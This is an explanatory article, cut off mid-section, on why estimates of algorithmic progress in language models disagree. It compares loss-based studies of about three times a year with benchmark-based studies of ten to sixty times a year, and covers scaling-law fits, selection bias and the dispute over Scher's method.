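# Why loss-based and benchmark-based estimates of algorithmic progress in language models disagree

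## What do loss, benchmarks and algorithmic progress mean?

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and developers train it by running enormous amounts of computation over enormous amounts of text. The word "algorithmic" is a bit loose, because better training data also reduces the computation needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, acknowledges this in its Gradient Updates newsletter and prefers the term "software progress".

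Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predict text and found that the computation needed for a fixed result falls about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used test scores instead and estimated that it falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

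### Tokens, pretraining and loss

Before a model processes any text, separate software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very long sequence of tokens and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent here because a more predictable token takes fewer bits to record.

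Cross-entropy loss, usually just called "loss", measures how well a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct next token, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 on three tokens give the same loss, because the average of ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2 is 2 ln 2 = ln 4. A lower loss means better predictions. Loss never reaches zero on real text, because no model can predict every next token with certainty.

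Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two carry the same information. A loss of ln 4, about 1.39, gives a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. The "log-perplexity" on some charts is the loss itself. Small changes in loss are bigger than they look, since a drop of 0.1, from 1.39 to 1.29, lowers perplexity by about 10%, from 4 to about 3.6.

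A loss figure means little unless you know which text and tokenizer produced it. Suppose a model's total loss on a paragraph is 120. If one tokenizer cuts the paragraph into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.2 and the perplexity is 3.3. If another cuts it into 80 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.5 and the perplexity is 4.5, even though the model predicted the paragraph equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) gives this as one objection to comparing developers by perplexity. The usual remedy is to score a series of models on the same held-out text, which none of them saw in training. In November 2026 OpenAI published such a series for 13 of its own models, scored on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration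 in pretraining loss*.

### Training compute, post-training and benchmarks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The standard approximation, which Ho and colleagues use, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong Chinese model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

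Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Much of what users notice in a model comes from post-training, including a good deal of its skill at science problems and coding. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Post-training has also taught many recent models to reason at length before they answer. That reasoning uses inference compute, the compute used to produce answers, which is not counted in training compute.

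A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually a percentage. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions across many subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A benchmark with scores this close to the maximum is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones, so it is a poor measure of progress over many years.

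Capability indices are meant to get around saturation. A capability index is a single number fitted to a model's scores on many benchmarks of different ages and difficulties. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on that scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The units are arbitrary, so it is mainly the differences between models that are informative.

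Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has an internal variant, the AECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. METR's index is called the MCI. Scher used a simpler index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.

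### The compute-efficiency gain

With a result and a cost in hand, algorithmic progress becomes a ratio:

compute-efficiency gain = compute needed then ÷ compute needed now, for the same result

If a result took 10²⁴ FLOP two years ago and takes 10²³ today, efficiency has improved by a factor of 10 in two years, or about 3.2 per year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. It is the amount of compute that the reference year's methods would have needed to get the same result. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

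The measured gain depends on what counts as "the same result". Suppose a developer adds a lot of worked mathematics to the training text. With the old mix, a model needed 10²⁴ FLOP both to reach a certain loss on news articles and to score 60% on a mathematics benchmark. With the new mix, it needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP to reach that loss and 10²³ FLOP to reach that score. The gain is a factor of 1.25 measured by loss and 10 measured by the benchmark, and both figures are correct.

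Even with a single metric, the estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses this problem for image classifiers, where an earlier study had found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. Old methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so the gain from better algorithms looks small, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes the gain look huge.

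Text prediction has the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer's advantage measured by loss was 6.3-fold at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Only the scale differed between the two comparisons.

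Catch-up progress, which Scher measures, is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain at the highest capability and compute levels of the time. It is harder to measure because it involves guessing how older methods would have performed with more compute than anyone ever used with them.

### Halving times and yearly factors

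Some studies report a halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half, and others report the factor by which it falls each year. A halving time of m months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/m). Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a halving time of about 8 months, or about 2.8 times a year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5 to 64 times a year, a range that includes nearly every other estimate. A factor of 10 a year is a halving time of about 3.6 months, and a factor of 60 is a halving time of about 2 months.

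The estimate also depends on what the cost includes. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. But the essay attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper chips, which leaves a factor of 100, or about 1.9 a year.

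The gaps between these yearly factors widen quickly as they compound. Over three years, 3 times a year becomes 27 times, 10 becomes 1,000 and 60 becomes 216,000. If a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP, achieving the same result three years later would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the slowest rate, 10²² at the middle rate and 4.6 × 10¹⁹ at the fastest. A single data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 29 years, 290 days and 32 hours respectively. The overall estimate for catch-up progress in Scher's post is lower than the fastest rate, at 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

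The middle figure, 10 times a year, is the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author says it might change from day to day. Another 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The adjusted figure is close to the loss-based one, but it concerns the cost of running models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rightly objects to treating the two as independent measurements of the same thing.

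The main estimates differ in nearly every respect that affects the answer:

| Estimate | Period | Fixed result | Counted as cost | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on two standard text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank | Pretraining compute | 2.8 (95% interval 1.8–5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models up to 2025 | Value of a capability index | Compute of the final training run | About 6 (range 1–50) |
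| Scher (2025) | 2023–2025 | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Mostly pretraining compute | 16–60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress* (2025) | Up to 2025 | Benchmark performance | Price of running the model | 5–10; about 3 net of hardware and competition |
| Epoch AI, newsletter's best guess | Recent years | Capability in general | All training compute, including post-training | About 10 (80% interval 2–50) |

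## How do loss-based studies arrive at about three times a year?

The figure of about three times a year comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2024. A revised version with somewhat different numbers appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The researchers used existing results for language models from 2012 to 2023 instead of training their own. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and publication date, then calculated the rate of progress from the fitted numbers.

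The data end in 2023, so the estimate is a historical baseline, and progress may be quite different now. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that loss on OpenAI's test set has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered perplexities for more than 400 models, taking most from about 200 papers and measuring 25 models' perplexities themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper articles. Researchers have used these texts for many years, so perplexities are available for both GPT-3 and the recurrent networks of 2012, which came before the transformer.

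The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training data size. About 231 models had all four, and slightly fewer than half were transformers. Some papers reported a dozen variants of one model, so the analysis included at most three models per paper to avoid counting near-copies as independent evidence. It also excluded models that look up text in a database while predicting, and models that learned from a stronger model's outputs, because these probably scale differently.

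### A scaling law with a date in it

The starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

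This law describes a single training method. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × e^(gt) and D_eff = D × e^(ht)

where t is the number of years since a reference year, and g and h are growth rates. If h is 0.7, effective data doubles every year, because e^0.7 is about 2. A model trained on a billion tokens then gets the same benefit from its data as a model from the year before trained on two billion. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

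The fit gives g and h only indirectly. With effective data in the formula, the data term becomes B × e^(−βht)/D^β. Fitting it to the models gives the exponent β and the product βh, the yearly rate at which the term shrinks when D stays the same. Dividing the product by β gives h. In the preprint, β is 0.040 and the product is 0.036, so h is 0.90. For parameters, the exponent is 0.068 and the product is 0.004, so g is about 0.06. Together, g and h add up to 0.96, which means compute efficiency grows about 2.6 times a year, or the compute needed halves every 8.7 months.

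Repeating the fit on 100 randomly resampled versions of the data, to measure the uncertainty, gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median is the source of "about every 8 months".

Because the calculation divides by such a small exponent, a small change in the exponent changes the result a lot. In the published version, Ho and colleagues report a β of 0.030 instead of 0.040, with almost the same yearly product, so h rises from 0.90 to about 1.27. The preferred formula's median halving time falls to 6.1 months, which is equivalent to progress of 3.9 times a year.

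The fit also can't establish whether the gains came from using data or parameters more efficiently. Its estimates attribute nearly all of the progress to the use of data, but neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because when one comes out higher the other comes out lower. Only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the study, says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters.

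### How the authors chose a formula

A scaling law can include time in many ways, and the authors tried about 90 versions, combining 15 formulas with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. Some formulas let only data efficiency or only parameter efficiency improve. Others gave each test text its own constants or rate of progress, or let the exponents change over time.

The researchers compared the formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each formula to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. The formula they chose has separate values of A and B for each test text but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. Another formula predicted slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0485 against 0.0486, but it needed two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each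 text.

Formulas that assumed no algorithmic progress had errors of at least 0.063, which is good evidence that later models got more out of the same parameters and data. It is much weaker evidence for any particular rate of progress, because formulas that predict about equally well give different rates. Pooling the ten best formulas in the preprint gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That interval is equivalent to progress of between 1.6 and 256 times a year.

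The published version pools a larger set of formulas and gets a median halving time of 7.5 months, which is almost exactly three times a year. Its abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which matches Epoch AI's recalculated range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The authors are sceptical of the fastest rates in that range, but their data don't rule them out.

Later work often repeats the preprint's narrower interval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses the 8.4-month estimate and the same interval for its pretraining rate. The central estimate changed fairly little between versions, but the interval widened.

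Adding a term for the tokenizer's vocabulary size changed the preprint's halving time only to 8.0 months. Counting every token a model processed, including repeats, gave 9.1 months if models with an unknown number of passes through the data were assumed to have made one. Excluding those models gave 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months.

The preprint also uses the more direct method of choosing a loss level and measuring how much less compute later models needed to reach it. The required compute halved every 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM and every 5.9 months for the level of GPT-2, though both models are from 2019. Because the result depends so much on the level chosen, the preprint uses this method only as a cross-check.

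### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Loss fell between 2012 and 2023 partly because algorithms improved and partly because developers trained much larger models on much more data. Ho and colleagues estimated how much each change contributed using Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. The effect of each change depends on which others are already in place. For example, how much better use of data reduces loss depends on how much data there is. Shapley values account for this by averaging the effect of each change over the different orders in which the changes could have come.

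The preprint attributes about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to algorithms. The algorithmic share is 19% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, and only 5% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Overall, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for the rest.

The share probably fell because spending on compute grew rapidly, not because algorithmic progress slowed down. Extrapolating the fitted rate from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Allowing the rate of algorithmic progress to change at various dates usually gave a slightly faster rate for the later period, although the data were too noisy to show much.

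The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and the study reports that it never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models. The formula applies the same efficiency gain to small and large models, but the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* indicate that the gain depends on scale and on the choice of reference model.

The study provides less information about individual inventions. A variant of the formula with a separate term for transformers gives them an advantage of 7.2-fold in the preprint and 9.6-fold in the published version, with wide intervals in both. Epoch AI equates this with almost two years of algorithmic progress, and equates the Chinchilla law, a rule for balancing model size against data, with another 8 to 16 months.

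### Turning a fall in loss into a compute factor

Suppose a new method reaches a lower loss than an old one with the same compute. To express the improvement as a compute-efficiency gain, you need to know how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the lower loss. If its loss follows a curve of the form

L = E + aC^(−γ)

where C is training compute and a and γ are constants, then reaching a loss L takes compute of

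C = (a/(L − E))^(1/γ)

Call the old loss L1 and the new loss L2. Dividing the compute for L2 by the compute for L1 cancels the constant a and leaves

compute factor = ((L1 − E)/(L2 − E))^(1/γ)

This curve has a single term for compute, while the Chinchilla law has separate terms for parameters and data. The simplification is valid when a developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and data, because both error terms then shrink at the same rate and γ equals αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β are both around 0.3, which makes γ about 0.15.

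A formula that predicts loss from compute alone isn't valid for the historical models, whose ratios of parameters to training data span more than five orders of magnitude. It would predict the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as for a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. When Ho and colleagues tried such a formula, its prediction error was about 0.72, roughly 15 times that of their preferred formula, and it gave implausible halving times of one to five months.

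Because of the exponent 1/γ, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With γ at 0.15, halving the gap between the loss and the floor takes about 100 times as much compute. The answer therefore depends heavily on the floor. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the compute factor is about 2 with a floor of 1.0, because the gap shrinks by a tenth, and about 100 with a floor of 1.8, because the gap halves.

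Measuring the floor for real text directly would take a perfect predictor, so researchers estimate it from how the loss curve flattens as compute grows. Models far above the floor provide little evidence of where it is. The problem is a bit milder in practice than the example suggests, because researchers fit the floor and the exponent γ to the same curve. A higher estimated floor comes with a larger γ, and the two changes partly cancel.

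Suppose, for instance, that an old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.5 with 10²² FLOP. Floors of 0 and 1.5 can both fit those two results exactly, with different exponents. Now a new method does better than 2.5 with 10²² FLOP:

| Assumed floor | Fitted γ | Compute factor if the new loss is 2.4 | Compute factor if the new loss is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 2.8 | 280 |
| 1.5 | 0.088 | 3.3 | 2,600 |

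The choice of floor barely affects the answer for a small improvement, but it changes the answer almost tenfold for a large one, where the old curve has to be extended far beyond any observed results.

Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero because they could not estimate it from their data. As a check, they fitted a version with a floor and got a halving time of 8.8 months (interval 4.2 to 18.7), close to the main result. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was practically zero, which made the two versions nearly the same formula.

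### Selection bias

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. This is clearly false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that it can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether developers with better algorithms do larger or smaller training runs than others in the same year.

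If developers with better algorithms do larger runs, their models have low loss partly because of the algorithms and partly because of the scale. The fit doesn't account for the difference in algorithms, so it attributes both effects to scale and the fitted exponent is too high. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by that exponent, so it is too low. If those developers do smaller runs instead, scale looks less useful than it is, so the exponent is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

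Better algorithms could plausibly go with either larger or smaller datasets. The developers with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers, but a developer whose algorithms are good enough to produce the leading model with a modest amount of data has less reason to pay for more.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was about 1.6 times a year (a continuous growth rate of 45%). The standard method estimated about 1.2 times a year (16.5%) when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and about 2.5 times (93%) when it was −0.5. The exact size of the error depends on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

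Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and change only the scale also hint at the direction of the bias. Selection bias is impossible in these experiments, and they give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. The correction applies to the growth rate, not the yearly factor, so 2.8 times a year would become about 1.1 times a year, which would mean there was hardly any algorithmic progress.

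Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons not to take the ninefold figure literally. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the range of model sizes in their data, since about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The floor probably matters too. The Chinchilla law includes one, but the preferred formula in the 2024 study doesn't. In the example above, raising the floor from 0 to 1.5 more than doubled the exponent. Ho and colleagues discount this explanation because adding a floor left their exponents almost unchanged, but the fitted floor in that check was close to zero.

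The basic criticism still stands. In the newsletter, Epoch AI's Ho calls it a potentially devastating rebuttal of the study, but still considers "several times per year" plausible because several different methods support it. Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but it had little effect on the numbers.

### A controlled comparison: the NanoGPT speedrun

Whitfill suggests experiments as one way to avoid selection bias, and the NanoGPT speedrun is fairly close to an experiment. Since 2024, entrants in this public competition have tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The target is 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and every entry runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entries in the main track can use at most about 124 million parameters for each token. The training data are also fixed, so nobody can win with a bigger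 model or a better dataset.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimated the training compute of the record-holding entries and found a total efficiency gain of roughly 30-fold, or about 1.6 times a year. Architectural changes contributed the most. Training time is a good proxy for training compute here because almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, with only a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster.

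The yearly rate depends on the start date. Gundlach spreads the 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the competition's starting point resembles GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Spreading it over the two years of the competition instead would give more than five times a year. Using the longer period is a judgement that makes sense if contestants were largely applying ideas the field had developed since GPT-2.

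Earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same rate at this scale, 1.58 times a year. The agreement is partly luck, since for 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold.

Gundlach also estimates that better data and better use of data would add another factor of about 10, which raises the rate to around 2.2 times a year. That is closer to Ho and colleagues' 2.8, but it is no longer purely loss-based, because the extra factor comes from comparing how many tokens different models needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The factor also relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

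The speedrun's rate could be biased in either direction. Contestants tune their entries to one target on one dataset, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. That would make the rate too high for models in general. But the competition also leaves out improvements that help only at large scale, which would make the rate too low for frontier models. The speedrun is therefore better evidence about small models than about the systems people use.

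### What the method leaves out

Ho and colleagues wanted to measure progress in pretraining, so they excluded improvements made after it, such as better fine-tuning, prompting a model to reason step by step, combining it with a search procedure, or giving it tools. Learning to look up facts or run programs can make a model more useful, but it doesn't change the model's loss on a Wikipedia article.

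Better training data counts as progress only if it lowers loss on the chosen test text. Adding code, for example, could show no progress on Wikipedia or old newspaper articles, or even a decline if the code displaced ordinary prose. When better data does lower the loss, the method can't separate its effect from that of better algorithms.

The choice of training text can also exaggerate progress. In one comparison that the preprint cites, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. The study estimates that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change alone had the same effect as almost four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect this problem to affect only a few of their models.

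The problem is much worse for a study that compares training datasets. For this reason, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) rejected loss on a fixed text and scored their models on ten benchmarks.

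## How do benchmark-based studies arrive at ten times a year and more?

A benchmark-based study fixes a score instead of a loss and tracks how much compute models need to reach it. This requires each model's release date, benchmark results and training compute. Benchmarks saturate quickly, and many leading developers don't publish their training compute, so the datasets are small and mostly cover two or three years.

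The best-known benchmark-based estimates are between 10 and 60 times a year, but some methods give about 3 times a year, close to the loss-based figure. In one case, a slightly different calculation raises the estimate from about 3 to 20 times a year on the same data.

### The least compute that reaches a score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, uses the most direct method. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis index. For each of 13 score levels from 5 to 65, Scher kept only the models that reached that level with less compute than every earlier model that had reached it. A straight line fitted to these models by release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

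The method fixes a minimum score and counts almost only pretraining compute when measuring what it takes to reach that score. The database generally leaves out post-training compute, which Scher believes is less than 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of these models. It also leaves out inference compute, even though reasoning models are scored at their highest reasoning setting.

The rates vary enormously between levels:

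| Minimum score | Period | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
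| 45 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 6-fold |

Only one model had reached 65, so that level has no slope. The median slope for the other twelve levels is 16 times a year. To get the higher figure, Scher averaged the logarithmic slopes with subjective weights, giving most weight to levels with many record-setters and none to levels above 45. This average is 57 times a year, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

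The higher figure depends heavily on the 45 level. The line for that level covers less than seven months, during which the required compute falls roughly 330-fold, and extending that rate to a full year gives the factor of 30,000. Without this level, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25 times a year. The median hardly changes, so it is the better summary of the table.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to about 46-fold a year. The newer model reasons before it answers, and it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index. This can't explain the whole reduction, because the two base models performed about equally well before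 post-training.

### Missing and mistaken compute figures

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. Scher's main analysis uses only those graded "confident" or "likely", and it omits models with no estimate, including many from closed developers. Using only the "confident" estimates gives a weighted average of 47 times a year and a median of 13. Using every estimate gives a weighted average of 55 and a median of 70, but some of the individual slopes become absurd. The slope for a score of 50 is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times a year, based on three models released within nine weeks.

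Omitting one model can change a slope considerably. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute. OpenAI's o1 reached that score earlier and plausibly used less, but it is omitted because it has no usable compute estimate. If it did use less, including it would start the line lower and make the slope less steep. Scher considered estimating compute for such models but decided it was beyond the project's scope.

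Mistakes in the compute figures don't cancel out either, because the method uses the lowest compute at each level. A model whose compute is understated is likely to set a record and steepen the line, while overstating a model's compute usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach the level. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200 times a year because of a few wrong entries, including those for Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which Scher then corrected.

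The low score levels have a different problem. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, so all four lines start with its very large training run. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. Starting from a model trained with less compute would reduce the slope for a score of 5, and probably for 10 and 15 too. Scher partly allowed for this by giving these levels less weight.

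Artificial Analysis also estimated some of the older scores, by an unclear method. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, gives a median of about 17 times a year and a weighted average of about 71, so the estimated scores don't seem to account for the result.

### The dispute over Scher's method

The most detailed criticism came from Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Shah first suggested that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people in the field think these models used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which would make them easy to overtake. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 times a year, with the median still at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop from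 57 to 44 was large for removing only two models.

Shah also argued that the method is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter, since its results with the "confident" estimates range from 1.15 to 19,400 times a year. Scher agreed that this undermines any particular number, but pointed out that even the low results are generally higher than Scher's previous estimate of 3 times a year. Eleven of the twelve rates in the table above exceed 5 times a year.

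That is decent evidence for a rate above 3, though weaker than eleven independent measurements would be, because a model that scores 45 also counts towards every lower level. One very efficient model can therefore steepen several lines. The lines for 15, 20 and 25 all end on the same day in July 2025, and those for 30 through 50 on the same day in September.

Shah had other reasons to expect an overestimate, including contamination and the growing use of reasoning, which shifts compute from training to inference. Scher replied that learning to reason is an algorithmic improvement, just as the transformer was, but accepted that this shift makes the comparison less straightforward.

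Scher and Shah made fairly similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that the least compute needed to reach a score of 65 a year later would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, but added that this measure probably overstates true catch-up progress.

### Records and averages

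Scher's method follows the most efficient model at each level, and that record can improve much faster than the average model does. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) calculated both rates for the same 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

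A regression that predicts a model's score from its compute, developer and release period gives an estimate of average progress. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) used compute 7.5 times as efficiently as models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). The midpoints of these periods are about 20 months apart, so efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

Mertens and colleagues then found the smallest training run that reached a score of 15%, after adjusting for random guessing. It shrank 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when they included small ones. A model had passed this threshold by January 2023, so these reductions took at most 26 months, equivalent to at least 6-fold and 63-fold a year respectively. The same dataset therefore gives about 3.5, 6 or 63 times a year, depending on whether the estimate is based on the average model,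 the best from the major developers or the best from any developer.

Models differ in efficiency even within the same developer and period. In this dataset, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. With that much variation, the record for least compute would keep falling as more models came out, even if the average model never improved. Some record-setting models may also be specialised ones that happen to do well on the benchmark.

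For some purposes the record is still the right thing to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Regulators who monitor training runs above a certain amount of compute need to know how little compute anyone could use to build a dangerous model, and the average developer's efficiency is much less relevant to them.

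### Separating compute from algorithms within model families

Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tackled this by first comparing models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

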